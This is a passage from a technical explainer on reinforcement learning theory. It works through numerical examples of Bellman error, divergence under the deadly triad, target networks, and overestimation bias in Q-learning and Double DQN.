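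Scherrer then generated random chains of 2 to 30 states, with random features, random data distributions and four discounts from 0.9 to 0.999. TD was closer to the true values than the residual method in more than half of the problems, but the residual method did better on average because TD's occasional failures were so large.

Large neural networks can fit almost any targets on the data they have, but *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a low Bellman error does not guarantee accurate values. The Bellman error of a state-action pair equals its value error minus $\gamma$ times the average value error of the next pair. With $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 1 to every true value gives a Bellman error of 0.01 everywhere. Randomly adding or subtracting 1 gives an average absolute Bellman error of 1, although the values are equally wrong. The paper proves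 that, for this $\gamma$, if the average absolute Bellman error along the policy's own path is 1, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

When transitions are missing from the data, values can satisfy the Bellman equation without having any relation to the actual returns. Suppose every reward is 0 and the data contain one transition, from a first state to a second. At $\gamma = 0.99$, values of 99 for the first state and 100 for the second satisfy the equation exactly on that transition. So do infinitely many other pairs, because the data don't constrain the second state's value.

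The experiments used five simulated robots with deterministic physics, which removes the double-sampling problem. The task was to estimate the action values of a fully trained policy from data collected by a noisier copy of it. The noise level, from 0.1 to 0.5, set both the chance of a random action and the size of the disturbance added to the other actions. One network minimised the Bellman error directly. Another used fitted Q-evaluation, which regresses onto targets from a frozen copy of the network, as DQN does but without the maximum. The value errors are fractions of the average true value, while the Bellman errors are mean squares in raw units.

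| Robot and noise level | Residual: Bellman error | Residual: value error | Fitted Q: Bellman error | Fitted Q: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, none | 0.96 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,376 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, none | 1.11 | 0.06 | 46 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 138 | 0.03 |
| Humanoid, 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 484 | 0.10 |

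On HalfCheetah, the residual-minimising network's Bellman error was a tenth as large on the noisiest data as on clean data, but its value error rose from 3% to 50%. On all 25 noisy datasets, fitted Q-evaluation had the larger Bellman error and the more accurate values. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute this to the frozen target. A residual-minimising network can lower its error by adjusting the value of a next action that never appears in the data, whereas fitted Q-evaluation can only move its prediction toward the target. Fitted Q-evaluation still depends on the network generalising sensibly to unseen actions, and it sometimes failed. On another robot, Hopper, its value error reached 40% at noise level 0.4.

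The Bellman error tracked value error closely when the data were on-policy and the networks being compared were trained by the same method. But the loss of fitted Q-evaluation, the closest analogue of the loss that DQN minimises, tracked value error no better than the Bellman error did. These experiments held the policy fixed, so they don't cover Q-learning, where the policy changes as the values do.

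### When the target takes a maximum

Because the target takes a maximum over actions, the greedy policy depends on the weights. The projected Bellman equation is then no longer linear in the weights, and it can have no solution or several, as *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes. Both cases can occur in a task with one state.

Suppose a task has one state and two actions, both of which bring the same reward $r$ and return the agent to that state. One weight gives action 1 the value $w$ and action 2 the value $2w$. The discount is 0.9 and every recorded transition took action 1, so the weight must satisfy $w = r + 0.9\max(w, 2w)$. If the reward is −1, the true value of both actions is −10, but the equation has two solutions. When $w$ is negative, the maximum is $w$ and the solution is −10. When $w$ is positive, the maximum is $2w$ and the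 solution is 1.25, so the agent values its actions at 1.25 and 2.5 even though every reward is a penalty. If the reward is +1, no weight satisfies the equation, because a positive $w$ would have to equal −1.25 and a negative one would have to equal 10.

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, proved that the Q-learning equation for an agent with one weight can have one solution, two or none if the training policy ignores the learned values. Whether a solution exists was an open problem for a long time. According to Mehta and Meyn, De Farias and Van Roy studied the problem in 2000 but proved existence only for a smoothed equation, which replaces the maximum with an average under a randomised policy. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, proved that at least one solution exists and the weights stay bounded if the agent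 acts almost greedily during training, with a little exploration.

The one-state task shows why near-greedy data help. With a reward of +1 and a positive weight, the greedy agent takes action 2, so the data come mostly from action 2. The equation becomes $2w = 1 + 1.8w$, and $w = 5$ gives action 2 its correct value of 10. Action 1 gets 5, half its correct value, but the agent seldom takes it. A solution exists as long as action 1 makes up less than a third of the data. With a reward of −1 and near-greedy data, the only solution is $w = -10$.

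Other repairs guarantee a solution by changing the equation. Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, describe adding a penalty on the size of the weights. In the one-state task with reward +1 and data from action 1 only, the penalty coefficient must exceed 0.8, and a coefficient of 1 gives action 1 a value of 5 instead of 10. *Multi-Bellman operator for convergence of Q-learning with linear function approximation* (2023) applies the backup many times before each regression and proves that with enough repetitions there is exactly one solution, though not that the solution is accurate. In the same task, a solution appears at seven repetitions, but it values action 1 at 120. Twenty repetitions give 11.6, and fifty give 10.05.

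Kara lists three cases in which Q-learning with shared parameters converges. In the first, the features sort states and actions into bins, so the agent is in effect using a table of merged states. In the second, the task's rewards and transitions are exactly linear in the features. In the third, the training data cover the greedy policy's choices heavily enough.

An agent that can represent $Q^*$ exactly can still converge to the wrong values, even with near-greedy training. Mehta and Meyn built a task with two states, two actions, a discount of 0.75 and costs in place of rewards, so that the agent seeks the lowest value. They gave the agent two features, the true optimal value function and the optimal value function for a different set of costs. Under near-greedy training the equation had two solutions, one with almost all the weight on the correct feature and one with almost all the weight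 on the wrong feature. In 500 training runs from a single starting point, chosen to balance the outcomes, roughly half ended at each solution.

The wrong solution persists because the costs implied by its values match the real costs for the actions that look best under those values, 3.33 in the first state and 0.24 in the second, and differ only for the other actions. In the first state, the better action really costs 1.03, but the wrong values imply a cost of 4.49. The agent tries that action so rarely that its data have little weight in the regression. With a table, those few trials would correct the entry for that action alone, but here any correction to the shared weights would also disturb the values of the actions the agent takes all the time. From the first state, the resulting policy has a discounted cost of 6.6, compared with 2.9 for the best policy.

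## How bootstrapped values can grow without limit

An agent whose value estimates share weights may settle on the wrong values or never settle. In some tasks its estimates grow without limit even though every reward is zero. This can happen when an agent combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. A deep Q-network uses all three.

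### Two states and no reward

The best-known small example comes from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. As in Scherrer's example, state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to itself, and a single weight $w$ gives them the values $w$ and $2w$. Here every reward is 0 instead of 1, so both true values are 0 and $w = 0$ represents them exactly.

Suppose the agent starts at $w = 1$ and trains only on the step out of state 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a learning rate of 0.1. The target is $0 + 0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$ and the estimate is 1, so the TD error is 0.98. The update raises $w$ to 1.098, which also raises the value of state 2 to 2.196. The target is now 2.174, and the TD error grows to 1.076. In general the TD error is $(2\gamma - 1)w$, so each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098.

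| Updates | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 107 | 214 | 105 |
| 100 | 11,488 | 22,975 | 11,258 |
| 200 | 132 million | 264 million | 129 million |

This happens for any discount above 1/2 and any starting weight other than 0 (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*).

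Reward contributes nothing to these numbers. When values are stored in a table, each backup shrinks the initial guess by 1%, but here each update multiplies it by 1.098. The guess also determines the sign of the values, so an agent that starts at $w = -1$ reaches values of minus 132 million after the same 200 updates.

Adding a reward does not prevent the divergence. If every step gives a reward of 1, both true values are 100. After 100 updates, however, $w$ reaches about 11,700 if it starts at 0 and about −11,300 if it starts at −2.

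### Removing one part at a time

Without bootstrapping, the target for state 1 is the observed return, 0, so the TD error is $-w$ and each update multiplies $w$ by 0.9. Reducing bootstrapping without removing it can also stop the growth. With $n$-step returns, the target is $2\gamma^n w$, which falls below $w$ once $n$ reaches 69.

Without function approximation, the two states have separate entries. If the agent trains only on state 1, that state's entry moves to 1.98 and stops there, because the entry for state 2 stays at 2. This value is wrong but finite, and it goes to 0 once the agent also trains on state 2.

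Without off-policy data, the agent trains on each state as often as it visits it, so here it trains almost entirely on state 2. The TD error there is $1.98w - 2w = -0.02w$, and each update multiplies $w$ by 0.996. It takes about 24 of these updates to cancel one from state 1. The agent makes enough of them because it leaves state 1 once and never returns. Its weight rises to 1.098 and then falls below 0.01 after about 1,170 further steps.

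### The sign of the expected update

For any agent with linear features $\phi$ that evaluates a fixed policy, the average update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(b - A w), \qquad A = \sum_s d(s)\,\phi(s)\big(\phi(s) - \gamma\,\phi'(s)\big)^{\!\top}, \qquad b = \sum_s d(s)\,\phi(s)\,r(s)$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of the data that starts in state $s$, and $\phi'(s)$ holds the average features of the next state. With a single weight, $A$ is a number. If it is positive, the weight moves toward the solution $b/A$, provided that the steps are small. If it is negative, the weight moves away.

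Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works this out for the two-state chain when 99% of the data come from state 1:

$$A = 0.99 \times 1 \times (1 - 1.98) + 0.01 \times 2 \times (2 - 1.98) \approx -0.97$$

$A$ is positive only if state 1 makes up less than about 3.9% of the data. With equal data from both states, $A = 2.5 - 3\gamma$, which is negative for discounts above 5/6. Scherrer's version of the chain had no fixed point at a discount of exactly 5/6.

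With several weights, $A$ is a matrix, and small steps reduce the error in every direction if all of $A$'s eigenvalues have positive real parts. The argument Tsitsiklis and Van Roy used to prove convergence shows that this condition holds for linear agents trained on on-policy data.

The reward appears only in $b$, so it affects where the solution lies. The features, transitions, discount and data determine whether the estimates approach that solution or move away from it, so changing the rewards can neither cause nor stop this kind of divergence.

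### Baird's star

The two-state example has one weight for two states, and it diverges when the data underrepresent state 2. Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that values can diverge without a shortage of weights or underrepresented states.

The version that Murphy presents has seven states and eight weights, and the agent evaluates a policy that always moves to the seventh state. The estimated value of state $i$ is $2w_i + w_8$ for each of the first six states and $w_7 + 2w_8$ for the seventh. These features can represent any values for the seven states, just as a table can. All rewards are zero, and the data contain every state equally often.

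Suppose $w_7$ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. The first six states then have the value 3 and the seventh has the value 12. The target for each of the six is $0.99 \times 12 = 11.88$, so each has a TD error of 8.88. One update from every state, with a learning rate of 0.01, raises the six values to 3.89. The updates from the first six states also each raise the shared weight $w_8$, which is doubled in the seventh state's value, so that value rises to 13.06. The new target is 12.93, so the gap has widened from 8.88 to 9.04 when the updates should have narrowed it. Further sweeps widen the gap without limit.

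The estimates can therefore grow without bound even when the features can represent the true values perfectly, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also notes. This happens because the evaluated policy would spend all its time in the seventh state, where updates pull the values down, but only a seventh of the data come from there.

### Values that rise and then recover

Van Hasselt and colleagues also modified the two-state chain slightly by adding a second trainable number, $u$, so that the values became $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. With equal data from both states and $u$ held at 0, the values diverge as before. When the agent trains $w$ and $u$ together, the values first rise sharply and then return to 0.

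With $\gamma = 0.99$, very small steps and a start at $w = 1$ and $u = 0$, the value of state 2 climbs to about 2,300. The positive TD errors also push $u$ up toward 48, which moves the two states' features from 1 and 2 toward 49 and 50. An update from state 1 then raises both values by nearly the same amount. The small downward corrections from state 2 slightly outweigh these increases, so $w$ shrinks to 0.

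A neural network also changes its features as it trains, and van Hasselt and colleagues saw the same rise and recovery in many Atari networks. Until its values recover, though, such an agent chooses actions based on values in the thousands in a task where every reward is zero.

### What one update changes in a deep network

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, extended this reasoning to neural networks by asking how one training step moves every action value at once. For small steps, the answer is approximately

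$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \eta\,K D\,(\mathcal{T}Q - Q)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}Q - Q$ holds the average TD errors and $D$ the share of each state-action pair in the replay buffer. The matrix $K$, the neural tangent kernel, describes how much an update for one pair changes the value of another. Its entry for two pairs is the inner product of the gradients of their values with respect to the weights. In a table, $K$ is the identity matrix, so updating one pair leaves the other values unchanged. In the two-state chain the gradients are 1 and 2, so an update that raises the value of state 1 raises the value of state 2 by twice as much.

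The three parts of the triad thus appear as three factors, $K$, $D$ and the bootstrapped target inside $\mathcal{T}Q$, and they multiply. Achiam and colleagues prove that for a fixed $K$ the update is a contraction toward $Q^*$ under two conditions. The steps must be small enough not to overshoot, and for every pair $i$

$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j \ne i} |K_{ij}|\,D_j \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,K_{ii}\,D_i$$

The left side measures how much the updates for all other pairs change the value of pair $i$, and the right side measures how much pair $i$'s own updates change it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the total effect of the other pairs may be at most 1/199 of the pair's own effect. A network that generalises usefully will violate this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that it is too strict to explain why linear TD learning usually works. It still shows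 that wider generalisation and longer horizons both make a contraction less likely.

They also describe a feedback loop between generalisation and missing data. Suppose the replay buffer contains no example of an action that looks attractive in the next state. If the network generalises little, that action's value stays near its initial guess, so targets that use it are wrong but stable. If the network generalises widely, every increase in nearby values also raises that action's value, which raises the targets, which then raise the nearby values again.

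To test the diagnosis, Achiam and colleagues built PreQN, an algorithm that multiplies the TD errors in each batch by the inverse of that batch's $K$, which largely cancels the spillover within the batch. In Baird's star, where $K$ is invertible, the full correction would make the update the same as a table's. PreQN trained simulated robots stably without a target network, and its scores were near or above the best scores of the time.

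With neural networks, on-policy data no longer guarantee stability. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear example that diverges on-policy. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, attribute such divergence to an extra term, the TD error times the curvature of the network's output, which can outweigh the stabilising effect of on-policy data.

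### Following a true gradient

Gradient TD methods replace the semi-gradient with the gradient of a fixed objective, the projected Bellman error. In the two-state chain trained on state 1 alone, that objective is $(0.98w)^2$. Its gradient points away from zero, so gradient descent moves $w$ toward zero whatever the sign of $A$. A second set of weights estimates the average TD error associated with each feature, so the agent does not need two independent samples of the next state.

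*R-GTD* (2026) compares several of these methods, with 30 runs each, on Baird's star, where ordinary TD learning diverges. The established method GTD2 finished at an average distance of 1.58 from the solution's weights, and three settings of the new variant finished between 0.73 and 0.97. According to Fellows and colleagues, however, practitioners seldom use gradient TD methods because the second set of weights needs its own carefully tuned learning rate and may add variance.

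Greedy-GQ extends the approach to Q-learning, where the objective has several local minima. The method is guaranteed only to reach a point where the gradient is zero, which may be far from $Q^*$.

### Target networks

In the two-state chain trained on state 1 alone, a target network with weight $\bar{w}$ gives a target of $1.98\,\bar{w}$. The agent's weight $w$ settles at that value, and the next refresh copies it into $\bar{w}$, so each refresh nearly doubles the values. With a refresh every 100 updates, the values take about 100 updates to double, compared with about 7 without a target network. Van Hasselt and colleagues also report that divergence is slower with a target network.

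On Baird's star, a target network can prevent divergence. Fellows and colleagues, using a learning rate of 0.01, found that the values diverged when they refreshed the copy every 1, 5 or 10 steps and converged when they refreshed it every 500 steps or more. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, explain why this works on the star but not in the two-state chain. Baird's features can fit any targets exactly, so with enough training between refreshes, each refresh amounts to an exact backup, which is a contraction. In the two-state chain, the regression cannot fit both targets, and backup followed by regression is an expansion.

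Chen and colleagues also give an example with nonzero rewards, two states, two actions and a single feature. For discounts above 5/6, Q-learning diverges on this example from any positive start, with or without a target network.

Fellows and colleagues show that a target network makes no difference to long-run stability if the learning rate shrinks toward zero while the refresh interval stays fixed, because it then barely lags behind the network being trained. With a constant learning rate, they prove convergence to a neighbourhood of the fixed point if refreshes are rare enough and if the method would converge with each regression run to completion between refreshes.

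To secure the last condition, they propose adding a penalty that vanishes whenever the two networks agree, so that the fixed points stay the same. This cannot work in the two-state chain. The update must still be $0.98w$ when $w = \bar{w}$, so any linear penalty of this kind gives an update of the form $-kw + (k + 0.98)\bar{w}$. Training between refreshes converges only if $k$ is positive, and its limit is $(1 + 0.98/k)\,\bar{w}$, which is further from zero than $\bar{w}$.

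*Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (Piché, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that target networks act as an implicit regulariser, and replaces them with an explicit penalty on moving the network's outputs away from those of an older copy. This improved performance in the paper's experiments, but the method has the same limit, because the penalty vanishes when the network's outputs match the older copy's.

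### Penalties and truncation

A penalty on the size of the weights changes the fixed point, and can therefore guarantee stability. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) combines this penalty with a slowly moving target network and limits on how far that network's weights can move. For a fixed policy and suitably scaled features, the paper proves that the weights converge with probability 1 to the solution of $(A + cI)w = b$, where $c$ is the penalty coefficient. In the two-state chain trained almost entirely on state 1, any $c$ above about 0.97 makes $A + c$ positive.

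Chen and colleagues object that the penalty makes the agent effectively solve a task with a smaller discount, so it gets wrong values even with a table. In the one-state loop with a reward of 1 per step, the penalised value is $1/(0.01 + c)$, where $c$ is the penalty coefficient. A coefficient of 0.01 lowers the value from 100 to 50, and a coefficient of 0.1 lowers it to about 9. The values are still discounted sums of reward, but over a much shorter horizon than the designer chose.

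Chen and colleagues instead clip the estimates inside the targets to between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no optimal value is larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the clipping never excludes $Q^*$. They prove that Q-learning with a target network and this clipping reaches $Q^*$ up to an approximation error, provided the data-gathering policy keeps trying every action in every state. In their own example of divergence, the method converges and its greedy policy is optimal.

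The approximation error can be large. In the two-state chain with equal data from both states, the weight rises by 18.8% at each refresh until truncation takes effect, then settles at 59.4. The agent then values its states at 59 and 119 in a task with no reward. The theorem's error bound is 3,960 here, so this outcome is within it. The truncation limit stops the growth, but it also determines where the values settle.

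### More weights than states

Baird's star shows that extra weights alone do not prevent divergence. Combining them with a target network prevents it if the data cover every state, because the regression then fits every target exactly.

When the data omit a state, whether the values diverge depends on how strongly the network generalises to that state. Suppose the agent trains only on state 1 of the two-state chain and has enough weights to represent any pair of values. Let $\kappa$ be the change in state 2's value for each unit of change in state 1's. After each refresh, the agent fits state 1's target exactly, and state 2's value changes by $\kappa\gamma$ times as much as it did after the previous refresh. With $\kappa = 2$, as in the original features, the changes nearly double at every refresh, and the values diverge despite the extra weights. With $\kappa = 0.9$, the changes shrink towards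 zero, and values that start at 1 and 2 settle at about 10.0 and 10.1. These final values satisfy the Bellman equation on every transition in the data, but they reflect only the starting guess and the way the features generalise.

### What "does not diverge" means for linear Q-learning

All these counterexamples fix the data in advance. An agent that mostly acts on its own values collects data that change with them, and this can be enough to keep ordinary linear Q-learning finite. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, prove it for an agent with no target network, replay buffer, penalty or clipping. Their agent takes a random action with a small probability and otherwise favours high-valued actions, with a sharpness that depends on the weights' direction and not on their size once they are large. From some time onward,

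$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert w_t \rVert^2 \;\le\; \epsilon_t\,\lVert w_0 \rVert^2 + B$$

where $\epsilon_t$ shrinks to zero and $B$ is a constant that depends on the discount, the numbers of states and actions, the largest reward and the largest feature.

"Bounded" here means that the average squared length of the weight vector eventually falls to about $B$ or below, however large the weights were at the start. The paper builds on an earlier result of Meyn's, which gives a bound that holds with probability 1. Neither result implies that the weights stop moving, that they approach a solution of the projected Bellman equation, or that the values are close to $Q^*$. Liu and colleagues do prove convergence to $Q^*$ when the values are stored in a table. They also cite a proof that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even when $Q^*$ is exactly linear in the features, so a much stronger general guarantee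 is unlikely.

The proof works because, when the weights are large, near-greedy data make the average update point back toward zero. Liu and colleagues tested this on Baird's star with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a constant learning rate of 0.1, and the weights stayed bounded in ten runs of 1,500 steps. The theorem does not cover a deep Q-network, which has nonlinear features and trains on a buffer filled by older policies.

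## Overestimation from taking the maximum

Q-learning can also overestimate values without diverging, even when it stores them in a table and trains on every state. Its target uses the highest action-value estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

### The largest of ten noisy estimates

Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0. The agent's estimates have independent errors, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest of the ten averages 1.54, because taking the maximum selects the estimate with the largest error.

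Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that holds for any unbiased estimates. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the truly best action. The best action's estimate equals its true value on average, and the chosen action's true value is no higher than that. On average, then, the chosen action's estimate is at least as high as its true value.

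The bias shrinks when one action is clearly better than the rest, because noise then seldom changes which estimate is highest. It also shrinks when the errors are correlated, because an error that all ten actions share moves the maximum up as often as down.

### How the bias accumulates

Now let all ten actions give no reward and lead back to the same state, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and let fresh noise of this kind enter every backup. The first backup from zero gives 0.99 × 1.54, or about 1.5. The next backup starts from that value and adds another overestimate. The average estimate $x$ stops rising when

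$$x = 0.99\,(x + 1.54)$$

which gives about 152. After 100 backups the estimate averages 97, and after 600 it is within 1 of its limit.

| Actions | Average of the highest estimate | Value the loop settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 102 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 152 |
| 18 | 1.82 | 180 |

The noise averages out with a single action, but with ten actions the learned value of 152 would be exactly right for a different task that paid 1.52 points per step. The average TD error is zero at that value, so the training loss doesn't show the overestimation.

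The deadly triad needs shared weights but no noise or choice of actions, and it can make values grow without limit. In the ten-action loop, the backups are still a contraction, so the values stop growing at a finite level.

*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) tested the mechanism directly by adding zero-mean normal noise to the estimates inside the targets. Q-learning's values settled above the optimal values.

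### Thrun and Schwartz's account

The first analysis of this effect in Q-learning came from Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They treated the errors of a function approximator as random noise, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If all $n$ actions in the next state are equally good, each target is too high on average by

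$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

This is the largest the bias can be under their model. They expected the bias to come close to this limit in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and to be small in games with few good moves.

Thrun and Schwartz's experiment used a simulated robot with five actions, a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty of 1 for hitting an obstacle. With their most successful approximator, learning failed completely at a discount of 0.98, the highest they tried. One of the neural networks often learned values that exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in the task could exceed 1. Thrun and Schwartz blamed overestimation. But the networks also combined bootstrapping with replayed data, so the deadly triad may have contributed to errors that large.

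One suggested remedy is to put more observed reward into the target. In the ten-action loop, three-step returns would lower the final value from 152 to about 50, because they take the maximum only once every three steps.

### Roulette

Random rewards can cause the same bias in tabular Q-learning. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt gave an agent 170 roulette bets of $1 each, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, and the option of leaving the table, which ended the episode with a reward of zero. Each bet returned the agent to the same state, and the discount was 0.95. The best action after any bet is to leave, so the optimal value of a typical bet is −$0.053.

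After 100,000 updates of every action with a learning rate of $1/n$, the agent valued every bet at $22.63 to $22.67. With the larger rate $1/n^{0.8}$, the values were about $9.60. An agent that acted on either set of values would bet forever, with a discounted loss of about $1.

Both learning rates satisfy Watkins and Dayan's conditions, so the values must eventually converge to $Q^*$. The bias shrinks as the noise in the estimates averages out, but this takes far longer than 100,000 updates. The agent had also tried every bet 100,000 times, so the bias is not useful optimism that encourages it to explore actions it knows little about. *ADDQ* (2025) shows that better exploration would not remove the bias. It proves a lower bound on the bias in a similar small task, with learning rates of $1/n$, for every sufficiently exploratory way of choosing actions.

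### Separating the choice from its evaluation

The maximum does two jobs, choosing an action and supplying its value, and an error that makes the agent choose an action also inflates the value. Double Q-learning, the method van Hasselt proposed, gives the jobs to separate tables, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$. Each experience updates only one of them, picked at random. The target for an update to $Q_A$ is

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_A(s',a')\big)$$

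where $\arg\max$ means the action with the highest value. Updates to $Q_B$ swap the roles.

In the ten-action example, $Q_A$ picks the action with the most positive error in its estimates. $Q_B$ learned from different experiences, so its error for that action is as likely to be negative as positive, and the average target is 0, the correct value. In the roulette task, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning did. Van Hasselt also proved that the tabular version converges to $Q^*$ under conditions like those for Q-learning.

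Using separate estimates to choose and evaluate an action can cause underestimation when the actions differ in value. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and all estimates have unit-variance normal noise. $Q_A$ picks the worse action about 24% of the time, and $Q_B$ then supplies an unbiased estimate of that action's value. The double estimate therefore averages 0.76 and the ordinary maximum averages 1.20, while the true maximum is 1. By Van Hasselt's lemma, the double estimate is too low on average exactly when there is some chance of picking an action that is not the best.

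This underestimate, 0.76, is what an agent would earn on average if it chose actions the way $Q_A$ does. Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*. They modelled training as repeated backups with fresh, independent noise in the two estimators, and showed that any values that stay the same on average under these backups are the true values of some randomised policy.

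That policy need not be a good one. In their example, the first state offers a choice between staying, for 1.1 points per step, and moving to a second state that pays 1 point per step forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first state is worth 110 and the second 100. With noise uniform between −1 and 1, double Q-learning has three fixed points:

| Learned value of the first state | How often the agent stays |
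|---|---|
| 110.0 | 100% |
| 101.2 | 92.9% |
| 100.2 | 62.2% |

In the lower two rows, an agent that often leaves by mistake correctly learns that the first state is worth little more than the second. Noise then hides this small difference, so the agent keeps making the mistake. These solutions are only loosely stable, and a run of favourable noise can move the agent out of them. In simulations with normally distributed noise, nearly a third of runs had not found the optimal solution after 200,000 iterations.

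### Double DQN

A deep Q-network already has a second set of weights in its target network. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, used it for the second job. In their algorithm, Double DQN, the current network chooses the action and the target network evaluates it:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';w);\,\bar{w}\big)$$

The separation between choosing and evaluating actions is incomplete because the target network is an older copy of the online network. Right after each refresh the two are identical, so the target is the ordinary Q-learning one. Partly for this reason, a tuned version refreshes the target network every 30,000 frames instead of every 10,000.

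They also showed that the bias does not depend on randomness. If all $m$ actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero but are not all zero, some errors must be positive. The maximum is then too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, where $C$ is the mean squared error. For ten actions and $C = 1$, this bound is 1/3.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" fitted a polynomial for each of ten equally good actions to exact true values at a few states. Between those states, the ten fits differed from one another, and their maximum was too high by 0.47 on average. More flexible polynomials, which matched every sample, raised this bias to 3.35. A more flexible model can therefore overestimate more when data are limited.

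### Predicted and realised returns on Atari

The same paper includes the most direct early test of whether a deep Q-network's values match the reward it goes on to collect. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN and Double DQN on 49 Atari games, for 200 million frames each, with the same architecture and settings. At regular intervals, they ran the agent for 125,000 evaluation steps and averaged its predicted values. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted return that followed each visited state. If the predictions were unbiased, their average at the end of training would match this average return.

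DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. The paper plots six of the games, with six random seeds each. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates rose so high that they are plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the scores fell as the estimates rose. Double DQN's predictions were much closer to its returns.

Double DQN also usually played better than DQN. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score across games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. When each episode began from a position in a human expert's game, it rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. The score on Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, but the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%. On Pong, DQN already played optimally even though it slightly overestimated the values.

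Since only the target differed, the comparison is good evidence that the maximum caused much of the gap. The paper also takes the steadier learning in Asterix and Wizard of Wor as a sign that overestimation, not off-policy training in general, caused the instability there, although the two can reinforce each other.

The test compares DQN's predicted values with the returns of the agent's own policy, so it shows that the values were not accurate forecasts of those returns. It cannot show whether the values also exceeded $Q^*$, which is unknown for these games. The benchmark returns came from the best policy saved during training, so whenever play had deteriorated, the predictions were probably further from the current policy's return than the plots suggest.

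Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, repeated the measurement on 57 games with five seeds each. They ran nearly greedy agents and averaged the predicted values and the discounted returns over every state-action pair in the completed episodes, then subtracted the average return from the average prediction. They clipped the rewards as in training, so the two quantities were in the same units. Double DQN still overestimated its returns in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored no points.

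Deep Double Q-learning trains two sets of values on different batches, using a network that is mostly shared, and each set evaluates the actions selected by the other. The algorithm reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher than Double DQN in 47. Its average score, leaving out the top and bottom quarters of runs, was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

Splitting the two sets into fully separate networks reduced the predictions further, often below the actual returns, but the gain in score fell to 23%. Also giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the predictions again and made play substantially worse. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that less overestimation does not necessarily mean better performance.

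### Uniform and uneven errors

The effect on behaviour depends on how the errors are distributed. In a task that never ends, if every maximum is too high by the same amount $b$, every value rises by $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$. The values then overestimate the return, but the order of the actions is unchanged, so the greedy policy stays the same. Someone using the values to decide whether the task is worth doing at all would still be misled.

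When episodes end, the same error at every step no longer shifts all values equally, because the final step has no next state and so receives no bias. Take the three-cell corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose every maximum is 0.2 too high. Reaching the goal from cell 3 is still worth 1. The estimated value of walking back and forth between cells 2 and 3 satisfies $x = 0.9(x + 0.2)$, so $x = 1.8$. The greedy agent therefore turns back from the goal and gets a return of 0 instead of the predicted 1.8. The bias acts as a small reward for every step the agent stays in the task. Thrun and Schwartz expect Q-learning to fail when $\gamma > 1/(1+c)$, if each maximum along the path to a goal worth 1 is too high by $c$. In the corridor, any $c$ above about 0.11 is enough.

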